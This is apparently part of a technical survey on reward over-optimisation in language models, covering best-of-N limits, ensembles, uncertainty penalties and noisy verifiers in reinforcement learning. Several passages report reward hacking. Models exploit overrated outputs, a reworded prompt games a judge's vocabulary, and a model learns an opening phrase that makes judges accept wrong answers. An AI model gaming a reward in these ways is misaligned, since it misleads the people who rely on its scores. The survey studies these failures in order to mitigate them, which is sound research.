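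Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, some language models obtain arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the starting model. They also prove that with light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets the optimal model become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, though they warn that future sources of reward may not. Since over-optimisation also occurs with ordinary reward models, a link between errors and quality is probably a more common cause than heavy tails.

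### How much optimisation the preference data can support

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, so they should allow more optimisation before the true reward peaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for this effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

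√min(log M, K).

Their derivation treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It combines two limits:

1. A model that stays within a KL divergence of K can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K), even if it has perfect information.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others. The best of 2M normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above average, so the gain cannot exceed this either.

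The full version replaces M with pM, where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Noisy labels leave both upper limits unchanged but reduce the gain the theory guarantees for a given amount of data.

The theory implies that K should grow in step with log M. The KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly ten times as many responses per prompt. But the returns are small. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

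In this theory, optimising beyond the limit wastes effort but does no harm. The proxy in the proof is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, much like Smith and Winkler's corrected scores, so a higher proxy reward never means a lower true reward on average. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't guarantee such a proxy, so the true reward may fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. The table shows how much of the variation in this peak each formula explained (R²) after fitting an intercept and a slope.

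| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but often can't distinguish √log M from log M. For the smallest proxy, the difference was never statistically significant, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better. The choice affects predictions for larger datasets. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the rise seen across the experiment if √log M is right, and 74% if log M is right.

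Noise changed 33.6% of the labels and made the fits less tight, but the gain still grew slowly with M, probably because independent mistakes in different comparisons partly cancel during training.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They also trained for one pass in batches of 600, which gave one training step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. More varied prompts and longer training may account for part of the gain. The experiment also used no human labels and no reinforcement learning, although reweighting the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning gave similar fits.

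### Rare errors and common errors

The damage also depends on whether the optimiser can reach the responses that the reward model overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this using two proxies and a language model with only five possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
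| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The starting model has an average true reward of 0.31.

Wahi compares best-of-N with two other optimisers. Flexible tilting, a simplified stand-in for reinforcement learning, multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ × proxy score) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Bounded conditioning, a stand-in for rewriting a prompt, can shift probability only along one fixed direction and only up to a limit.

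With proxy A, best-of-N raises the true reward to 0.68 with eight samples. With more samples, it starts to select the overrated outputs, and the true reward falls to 0.35 with 64 samples and 0.18 with 256. With tilting, the true reward peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. Bounded conditioning ends at 0.60 because it reaches its limit before the rare overrated outputs dominate. Doubling that limit would lower the true reward to 0.40.

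With proxy B, all three methods lower the true reward. Best-of-N reduces it to 0.18 with two samples and 0.05 with four, and bounded conditioning ends at 0.04. A small budget protects against errors on rare outputs, but not against errors on outputs that the starting model often produces.

Wahi also gives a general limit on how much optimisation can increase the proxy's average overstatement of true reward. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width W, the increase is at most W·√(KL/2). This limit is useless once the KL divergence reaches 2, because the increase can't exceed W anyway. Best-of-N reaches that divergence with about 19 responses.

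An optimiser can exploit such errors without changing the model's weights. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Choosing N

To find a suitable N, a developer can label the true quality of a sample of responses. One set of K labelled responses per prompt gives the exact result for every N up to K. If the responses are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the chance that the best of N random draws has rank j is

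C(j−1, N−1)/C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose four responses, in rising order of score, are wrong, right, right and wrong. The chosen response is then right 50% of the time with one or two draws, 25% with three and never with four.

Gui and colleagues turned this into a test they call tail calibration, which compares the correctness of the highest-scoring eighth of responses with the average for the same prompts. If the top eighth did worse, they chose a maximum N on half the data and checked it on the other half. They tested 13 trained reward models on each of five tasks, using their public dataset of 32 responses per prompt.

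The top eighth did worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two responses, and correctness had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. Three others lowered correctness as soon as they had more than one response to choose from, and it had fallen by 8 to 17 points at 32. Limiting N raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in these six combinations and 0.9 points across all 65.

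Tail calibration was not clearly better than the simpler check of how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly, which predicted almost as well where a limit would help. The advantage of tail calibration is that it also indicates which values of N are at risk. It needs true labels, because the spread of the scores alone was a poor predictor. A set of 32 responses gives no information about what happens with 1,000, because a larger N depends on rarer responses than the set contains.

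Another option is to select less strictly. Soft best-of-N chooses response i with a probability proportional to e^(β × score of i). At β = 0 all responses are equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and β = 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues prove in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) that if scores lie between 0 and B, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N never exceeds βB, however many responses the model writes. With βB = 2 and 1,000 responses, the divergence stays below 2, compared with 5.9 for ordinary best-of-N. In Wahi's example with proxy A, soft best-of-N with β = 6 and a very large N would keep the true reward at about 0.67, while ordinary best-of-N would let it fall to 0.10.

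In a small experiment, Aminian and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter language model and treated another model's judgement as the truth. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the damage. Their theory suggests that softening has no advantage when the reward model is accurate, but it compares upper limits on the loss, so it doesn't prove which method does better in a particular case. In Gui and colleagues' tests, softening did about as well as limiting N, with average gains of 9.2 points on the six problem combinations and 0.7 points overall.

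*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a third method, Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of responses from a Poisson distribution. A developer can adjust the strength of selection continuously by changing the average number of responses. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the method comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. This trade-off doesn't show where the true reward peaks, because it only involves the proxy reward.

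The same paper's HedgeTune procedure searches for that peak by tuning N, β or the Poisson average against an independent measure of true reward. The paper reports clear improvements over ordinary best-of-N for little extra computation. With an error like proxy B's, however, the best setting would be a single response or a random choice, and selection would help only with a better reward model.

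## Does scoring candidates for robustness help?

A searcher can change the score itself instead of limiting N or selecting less strictly. A robustness-aware fitness rewards low variance, low uncertainty or a good worst case as well as a high mean. However, "robust" can mean several things, and a score that suits one meaning can pick the wrong candidate for another.

### Three aims and three scores

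For a design that must tolerate changes to its inputs, such as a machine that drifts from its setting, the score is the mean over random disturbances δ:

average of f(x + δ).

Another user may want results that vary little from day to day, even though the design itself never changes. If the outcomes have mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), a common score is

μ(x) − k·σ(x),

where k sets how much of the average the user would give up for steadier results.

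A searcher may also want to allow for the chance that the estimate is wrong. A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the estimated mean μ̂(x) after n evaluations:

μ̂(x) − z·σ(x)/√n.

A worst-case version scores each candidate by the lowest value still consistent with the evidence. More evaluations shrink the resulting penalty towards zero, but they only make the estimate of σ(x) more precise, without reducing σ(x) itself.

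Suppose a workshop has tested four machine settings and counted the parts made per day.

| Setting | Estimated mean | Mean if the setting drifts | Daily standard deviation | Days tested | Mean − 1 standard deviation | Mean − 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 85 | 16 | 4 | 84 | 84 |
| B | 95 | 94 | 20 | 25 | 75 | 87 |
| C | 92 | 86 | 4 | 4 | 88 | 88 |
| D | 94 | 88 | 12 | 144 | 82 | 92 |

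A has the highest estimated mean. B is the best choice if the setting will drift, C if the workshop needs steady output, and D if it wants the safest choice for a high average, given the tests so far. Another hundred days of testing might make A a safer choice than D, but it wouldn't make B's output steadier.

### What the penalties cost

Penalising variance changes the objective. The newspaper vendor from the first section earns most on average with 90 papers, with a mean daily profit of 140 and a standard deviation of 61. Maximising the mean minus one standard deviation leads to 62 papers, with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 11. Over 300 independent days, stocking 62 papers instead of 90 lowers the expected total profit by about 5,900, while the total from stocking 90 has a standard deviation of only about 1,060. A vendor who can survive a few bad days therefore has little reason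 to stock 62.

A lower confidence bound can favour a well-tested, mediocre candidate over a better one. Suppose that, after shrinkage, one candidate has an expected value of 96 with a standard deviation of 4, and another has 94 with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 88 and 92, so the second candidate is chosen even though its expected value is 2 points lower. If evaluations remain, using this bound also discourages further tests of the uncertain candidate, which could show which one is better. The upper confidence bound rule in Bayesian optimisation encourages such tests during the search by adding the uncertainty instead. Subtracting it makes more sense for a final commitment, or when further evaluations can't reduce the error.

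Estimating the variance also takes extra evaluations. A single score gives no information about σ, and an estimate from five scores is typically off by about a third. This error adds noise to the fitness. With ten normally distributed scores per candidate, subtracting two estimated standard deviations from the mean makes the fitness 78% noisier than the mean alone, and compensating for that takes about three times as many evaluations.

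Extra evaluations to score robustness don't help when every candidate has the same noise. Kruisselbrink points out that a variance penalty or a percentile then ranks candidates exactly as the mean does. In his runs on the noisy sphere, evolution strategies initially progressed equally fast at all noise levels, but stalled further from the optimum when the noise was larger. He quotes a formula in which the stalling distance is proportional to the square root of the noise, so 78% more noise would stop the search about a third further from the optimum.

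Taking a candidate's lowest observed score as its worst case penalises candidates that have been tested more. The lowest of 10 normally distributed scores averages 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 averages 2.5.

### Evolving designs that tolerate change

Averaging over disturbances takes several evaluations per candidate. To reduce the number, Jin and Branke describe spreading the disturbances evenly instead of drawing them at random, using the same set for the whole generation, or reusing the scores of similar candidates from earlier generations. The simplest method is to disturb each candidate once and let the population average out the effects. For a genetic algorithm with an infinite population and selection in proportion to fitness, this is equivalent to optimising the mean fitness over disturbances.

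Their survey reports that, in an evolution strategy, reusing the scores of neighbouring candidates worked better than disturbing each candidate once. It also reports a theoretical analysis of the sphere function, which found that it was better to use a fixed number of evaluations on a larger population than on several disturbances per candidate.

These results show how to compute a robust score efficiently, but they give little indication of how much robustness the designer gains or how much peak performance the designer gives up. The sphere function has no such trade-off, because random disturbances worsen every candidate's mean by the same amount and leave the best design unchanged.

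Jin and Branke also report that a design whose performance varies widely may still look robust when judged by its mean alone, because good and bad deviations around it can cancel. Some researchers therefore treat the mean and the variance as separate objectives and give the designer a range of trade-offs. The designer doesn't have to fix k in advance, but the search has to find many good designs instead of one.

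### Reward-model ensembles

A reward model's error is fixed, so scoring a candidate repeatedly produces no variation to penalise, and the searcher needs other evidence that a score may be wrong. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models with different random seeds, sometimes on resampled data, and use the variance of their scores to estimate uncertainty. Other methods need only one model, which may, for example, predict a variance along with each reward.

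Developers can combine the members' scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies these rules to three invented responses, each scored by three reward models.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − half the variance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oddly phrased | 10, 9, 5 | 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Plain | 8, 7, 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
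| Padded | 9.5, 9, 8.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 3 |

Between the first two responses, the mean picks the oddly phrased one, while the minimum and the variance penalty pick the better, plain one. When the padded response is added, every rule picks it, because all three models overrate length and give it similar scores that are far too high.

In general, suppose that member i gives a score of f + b + eᵢ, where b is an error that all members share and eᵢ is its own. Averaging cancels the eᵢ, and the variance between members measures only the eᵢ. Neither reveals b. If each member's total error has variance t² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the mean of K members has an error variance of

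t²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With ρ = 0.375, which is in line with the earlier figures for judges that differed only in training seed, five members halve the error variance, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 62.5%. In the Gaussian model with 100 candidates and s = t = 1, the winner's true value rises from 1.77 with one reward model to 2.05 with five, and cannot exceed 2.14 however many are added.

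Taking the minimum score is a poor choice when the ensemble members are equally uncertain about every response. With five independent errors of equal size, the minimum has 45% of the variance of a single score, whereas the mean has 20%.

Early results were encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used small reward models with 44 million parameters and preference data with 25% label noise. Training against a single reward model led to over-optimisation, but with ensembles the true reward stayed close to its best level over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Results were similar with 35% label noise. The paper concluded that ensembles remove the risk of over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, as one would expect if their members share some errors.

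### Chi-squared-regularised selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a method that limits how much selection can raise any response's probability. It doesn't estimate uncertainty for each response. They assume that the reward model has a small mean squared error on responses drawn from the starting model. The limit is needed because a very rare response can still have a huge error while hardly affecting this average.

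If a response has starting probability π₀ and score r, its new probability is

π₀·max(0, (r − τ)/c),

where c sets the degree of caution and τ is a threshold chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This formula maximises the expected score minus c times the chi-squared divergence from the starting model, which is half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the starting model's responses. With three equally likely responses that score 1, 2 and 3, and with c = 1, the threshold is 1 and the new probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

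Because the weights rise linearly, a rare error does much less damage than it would under exponential weighting. Suppose one response in a million wrongly scores 1 and all others score 0. With c = 0.1, the chi-squared formula raises its probability to 11 in a million. Exponential weighting, which multiplies probabilities by e^(r/0.1), would raise it to about 2%, and ordinary best-of-N with a million samples would choose that response 63% of the time.

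In practice, the algorithm draws N responses to estimate τ, then accepts or rejects responses at random according to their weights. Increasing N makes this approximation more accurate but doesn't make selection stricter.

Huang and colleagues prove that the method's expected true reward falls short of that of a good comparison model by at most a constant times

√C·ε,

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting model's responses. C measures how rarely the starting model writes the responses that the comparison model favours. If the comparison model picks evenly among correct answers and the starting model is correct 5% of the time, C is 20. No algorithm that only samples and scores responses can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. For best-of-N, even with the ideal N, the general guarantee shrinks only with ε^(2/3), so reducing the reward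 model's error to an eighth reduces the possible shortfall to a quarter.

The guarantee is useful only if ε is small, and the best c depends on C and ε, which the developer usually doesn't know. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, proxy A, which overrates rare outputs, has an ε of 0.13. With c = 0.075, the chi-squared formula gives a true reward of 0.76, compared with a peak of 0.68 for best-of-N. Halving or doubling c still gives a true reward of about 0.7. Proxy B, which overrates the most common output, has an ε of 0.64. With the same c, the true reward falls to 0.15, about half of the starting model's 0.31.

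In experiments, the chi-squared method had a smaller advantage than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-N at N = 8,192 on three benchmarks, using four reward models and the small language model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest reward model on school mathematics, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. The chi-squared method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations, but the error ranges overlapped in all except the one just described. The comparison also favoured the chi-squared method, because the researchers chose the best c but didn't tune N. They suspect the differences were small because the tasks had right-or-wrong answers, for which a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal.

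Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether average reward is the right measure. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so the size of a reward has no clear meaning, and they instead measure how often the chosen response beats one from the starting model. By this win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and in some constructed cases the chi-squared method, which Block also worked on, does worse by an arbitrarily large factor. The two analyses reach different conclusions because the cases that count against best-of-N involve rare responses with very high rewards, which have a large effect on the average but little on the win rate.

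A large N can still reduce the win rate, so Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top 1/M of responses, where the developer has to choose M. In the previous section's example, where the top-scoring 1% of responses were poor, choosing from the top eighth gives a win rate of about 0.88 for any large N, compared with a peak of 0.84 for best-of-N.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

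Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, criticise the chi-squared method as too conservative. It restricts every departure from the starting model's usual output in the same way, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there, and so may rule out better responses that are only slightly unusual. Their own method, a pessimistic version of best-of-N, lowers the score of each response separately:

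r − λ·‖P − T‖².

Here T is a set of the reward model's internal features for the response, and P is a smaller network's prediction of those features. The smaller network trains only on typical responses from the language model, so a large prediction error suggests that a response is unusual.

Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, up to 512 responses per question and a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained the predictor on answers to school mathematics questions from GSM8K, then tested it on new GSM8K questions, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

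| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from a large N, although accuracy still fell somewhat after its peak. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. Much of the benefit on those tests seems to come from relying less on a bad reward model.

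The penalty also needed a large weight. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues put the reward and the penalty on the same scale and varied their relative weights. With 20% of the weight on the penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5%, barely above the 71.2% without it. Raising the weight to 80% increased accuracy to 81.0%. When the predictor learned random features instead of the reward model's, the best accuracy was 74.9%. A larger predictor reproduced the features better but gave lower peak accuracy, because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

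In one example, a long, wrong answer fell from first to 996th among 1,000 responses. In another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first. The wrong answer also ignored the required format, which suggests that part of the gain came from rejecting badly formatted responses. A simple format check could reject some of these without a second network.

The main results compare the penalty with ordinary best-of-N, not with the chi-squared method. The criticism that the chi-squared method is conservative therefore rests mainly on the earlier experiments, in which it rarely did better than a well-tuned best-of-N. Yu and colleagues report a peak 3.3 points above best-of-N's on GSM8K, which is better evidence that their penalty can find good responses as well as avoid bad ones, at least with a weak reward model.

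### When the penalty helps

An uncertainty penalty improves selection only if the estimated uncertainty is largest where the score is most wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty limits the size of the reward's error. Yu and colleagues' proof has a similar condition. In their simplified setting, the reward model is exactly right about one set of features, and all its errors come from other features that the penalty can detect. As N grows, the true reward of the penalised choice then approaches the best available, while ordinary best-of-N still falls short of it by a fixed share.

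Wahi's two proxies show what happens when the condition holds and when it fails. Suppose the penalty is 0.2·ln(1/π₀), so that rarer outputs lose more points, and N is very large. With proxy A, the penalised scores of outputs a to e are −0.14, 0.21, 0.43, 0.25 and −0.06, so the choice is c, which has the highest true reward. Any multiplier from 0.08 to 0.55 gives the same result. With proxy B, the choice is a, the worst output, whatever the multiplier. Output a has both the highest score and the smallest penalty, so a stronger penalty increases its lead.

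For robustness scoring to help, uncertainty also has to differ between candidates. Banerjee and Gopalan simulated a version of RLHF that limits policy changes more tightly where reward estimates have higher variance. When the variances ranged from 3 to 100, this adjustment made bad outcomes less likely, reducing the standard deviation of the true return across simulated reward models from 0.13 to 0.04. The mean return stayed about the same (4.643 without the adjustment and 4.644 with it). When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. Some of the reduction may come from smaller policy changes, because the comparison confined the adjusted version to a region no larger than the unadjusted version's.

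The right size of penalty depends on how many candidates the searcher compares. In the earlier example, one kind of candidate has a true value of 5 and a noise of 1, and the other has a true value of 4 and a noise of 2. If we subtract k times the noise from each score, the best score among a hundred candidates of each kind averages 7.5 − k for the better kind and 9.0 − 2k for the noisier kind. The better kind comes out ahead on average only if k exceeds about 1.5. With 10,000 of each, k has to exceed about 2.9, so a penalty tuned for a small search may be too weak for a large one.

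Developers can check an uncertainty estimate by ranking labelled responses from most to least certain and measuring the reward model's errors on the more certain half. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) used this kind of test on three preference datasets. Existing methods, including ensembles, gave inconsistent results across datasets and measures, and the paper's own method did best. The labelled sample should include some responses that a strong optimiser selects, because ordinary responses may not reveal that the estimate is unreliable.

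## What do noisy rewards do to the training of language models?

Best-of-N and the robustness scores leave the language model unchanged, but reinforcement learning uses scores to adjust the model's weights, so errors in the scores can change its later behaviour. Random errors largely cancel across the many thousands of scores in a training run, as they do in a large population, but the model can learn systematic errors.

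### How rewards become weight updates

Policy-gradient methods let the model write a response y, score it, and make the response more likely if the score is high. One response gives the gradient estimate

R(y)·∇ ln π(y),

where R is the reward, π(y) is the probability of the response, and ∇ ln π(y) is the change of weights that raises this probability fastest. The average over responses equals the gradient of the expected reward, but single estimates can be far off. Suppose a model has one weight w, currently 0, and gives answer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and answer B otherwise. Then ∇ ln π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A earns 11 and B earns 10, single responses give estimates of 5.5 and −5, although the true gradient is 0.25.

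Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward doesn't change the average gradient estimate, because ∇ ln π averages to zero over the model's responses. Suppose a model is equally likely to give two answers, with rewards of 10 and 11, and ∇ ln π is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With a baseline of 10.5, both answers give a gradient estimate of exactly 0.25. If each reward also has noise with a standard deviation of 1, a single estimate is off by about 0.5, twice the gradient. Averaging over 16 responses reduces this error to 0.125.

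Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard method, takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give the usual form. Each response gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation),

and training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the others. GRPO also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability, so that one batch can't change the model too much.

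A larger group gives a better baseline and averages out more noise, but a fixed budget then covers fewer prompts. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of 8 and 30 on seven models with the same total number of evaluations. The average gains in accuracy were almost identical, at 21.3 and 21.4 points.

### Scoring whole models

Evolution strategies (ES) change the weights at random instead of sampling varied responses. Qiu and colleagues' version repeats these steps:

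1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise σεᵢ to all the weights of copy i.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation to get Zᵢ.
4. Add α·(1/N)·Σ Zᵢεᵢ to the original weights, where α is the learning rate.

The evolution strategies (ES) update moves the model towards the perturbed copies that scored well. It doesn't need backpropagation, the memory-intensive calculation that policy-gradient methods use to find ∇ ln π. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that ES maximises the average reward of the perturbed models. This resembles scoring a design by its mean performance over random disturbances.

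Each copy's score is a mean over the questions it answers, which averages out some of the reward noise. Suppose a copy answers half of 200 questions correctly, and a checker randomly accepts 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 20% of the right ones. The checker's errors then give the mean score a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. If the copies' true accuracies differ by less than this, much of the update is noise.

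MeZO (2023) applied SPSA's two-point estimate to all the weights of a language model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) treats it as a relative of ES with a single perturbation per update. MeZO and its early successors worked about as well as full fine-tuning on supervised tasks, where the training data supply the right answers, so those results don't show how well MeZO works with noisy rewards.

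### A verifier that makes mistakes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or a second model checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, the expected reward is

r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a = a + (1 − a − b)r.

If a grader accepts wrong responses with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, the expected reward is a + (1 − a − b)r, where r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. When a and b are the same for every response, the constant a has no effect on the expected gradient, which is the true gradient multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the expected gradient keeps its direction and 70% of its size. The noise in each estimate stays about as large, so estimating the gradient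 with the same relative precision takes about twice as many responses (1/0.7²). With a = b = 0.4, it takes about 25 times as many.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies this model to a whole training run. When 1 − a − b is positive, wrong answers die out and noise mainly slows learning. At zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and below zero wrong answers take over.

The derivation doesn't require the noise to be redrawn each time a response is scored. A deterministic checker makes the same error whenever it scores the same response, but a language model rarely generates the same long response twice. If the errors are unrelated to anything the model can learn, they average out across responses.

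In practice, reward errors often depend on the response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". Rule-based checkers tend to reject right answers written in an unexpected format. In one mathematics dataset, over 38% of the answers that such a checker rejected were correct.

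Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 60% of wrong answers with a certain opening. On a problem that the model can't yet solve, adding the opening raises its expected reward from 0.1 to 0.6, so the model learns to use the opening. Once every response has it, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, *a*, is 0.6, and only 20% of the gradient towards right answers is left. A developer who measured *a* before training, when the opening was rare, would have found a value close to 0.1.

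Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem if the aim is sound reasoning. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that flawed reasoning can still lead to the right option. A model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of earning a reward with four options and a 10% chance with ten. If the wrong options are implausible, a model can rule them out with poor reasoning and still earn a reward.

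Whether a model finds an error in the reward depends on what it already tends to write. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier noise, a model too weak to produce a response that triggers the error can't exploit it.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this doesn't restore the lost 30% of the gradient, because wrong verdicts also add to their spread. The table gives the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers in a large group.

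| Share of right answers | Exact rewards | a = 0.1, b = 0.2 | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.3 | 23% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.6 | 47% |

For each prompt, the update still points in the right direction on average. But very hard and very easy prompts lose much more of their influence than prompts of medium difficulty, so the combined update over all prompts changes direction.

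Noise also causes updates where there should be none. If all 16 responses in a group are wrong, exact rewards are all 0 and GRPO makes no update. If the verifier accepts wrong responses at a rate of a = 0.1, it accepts at least one of the 16 in 81% of such groups. When it accepts exactly one, that wrong response gets an advantage of 3.9.

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for when the error rates are known, where a is the rate at which wrong answers are accepted and b is the rate at which correct answers are rejected. The backward correction replaces each reward R with (R − a)/(1 − a − b), which equals the true reward on average. GRPO's normalisation removes any constant shift or scaling and would cancel this correction, so they bypass the normalisation. The forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected ones −(1 − b).

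The forward weights are the raw reward minus a constant baseline of 1 − b. The backward correction also subtracts a constant baseline, and it lengthens the step. When a and b are constant, the raw reward already gives the right direction on average, and neither formula identifies which verdicts were wrong. Any advantage over GRPO must therefore come from weighting the responses differently.

### Experiments with imperfect verifiers

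Cai and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. With artificial errors of a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, they report that both corrections nearly matched training with exact rewards. They also tried real verifiers: a rule-based checker, a language-model judge, and the checker with a small language model reviewing its rejections. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

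| Model | Untrained | Checker | Judge | Checker + appeals | Appeals + forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Training with the judge gave worse results than training with the checker for every model, and left Llama worse than before training. Appeals helped only one of the four models, perhaps because the second model also accepted some wrong answers. This fits the derivation, in which false acceptances reduce the gradient as much as false rejections do, and are more dangerous if the model being trained can learn to cause them.

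In another test, the error rate b depended on the answer's format. It was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, while a was 20%. By the simple formula, 35% to 75% of the gradient should have survived. Yet ordinary GRPO lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Neither correction is designed for errors that depend on format, so the change in weighting probably explains much of the improvement.

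Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no such benefit when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong reference answers for half the problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the forward correction and four other modifications of GRPO did about as well as plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3% below training on clean data.

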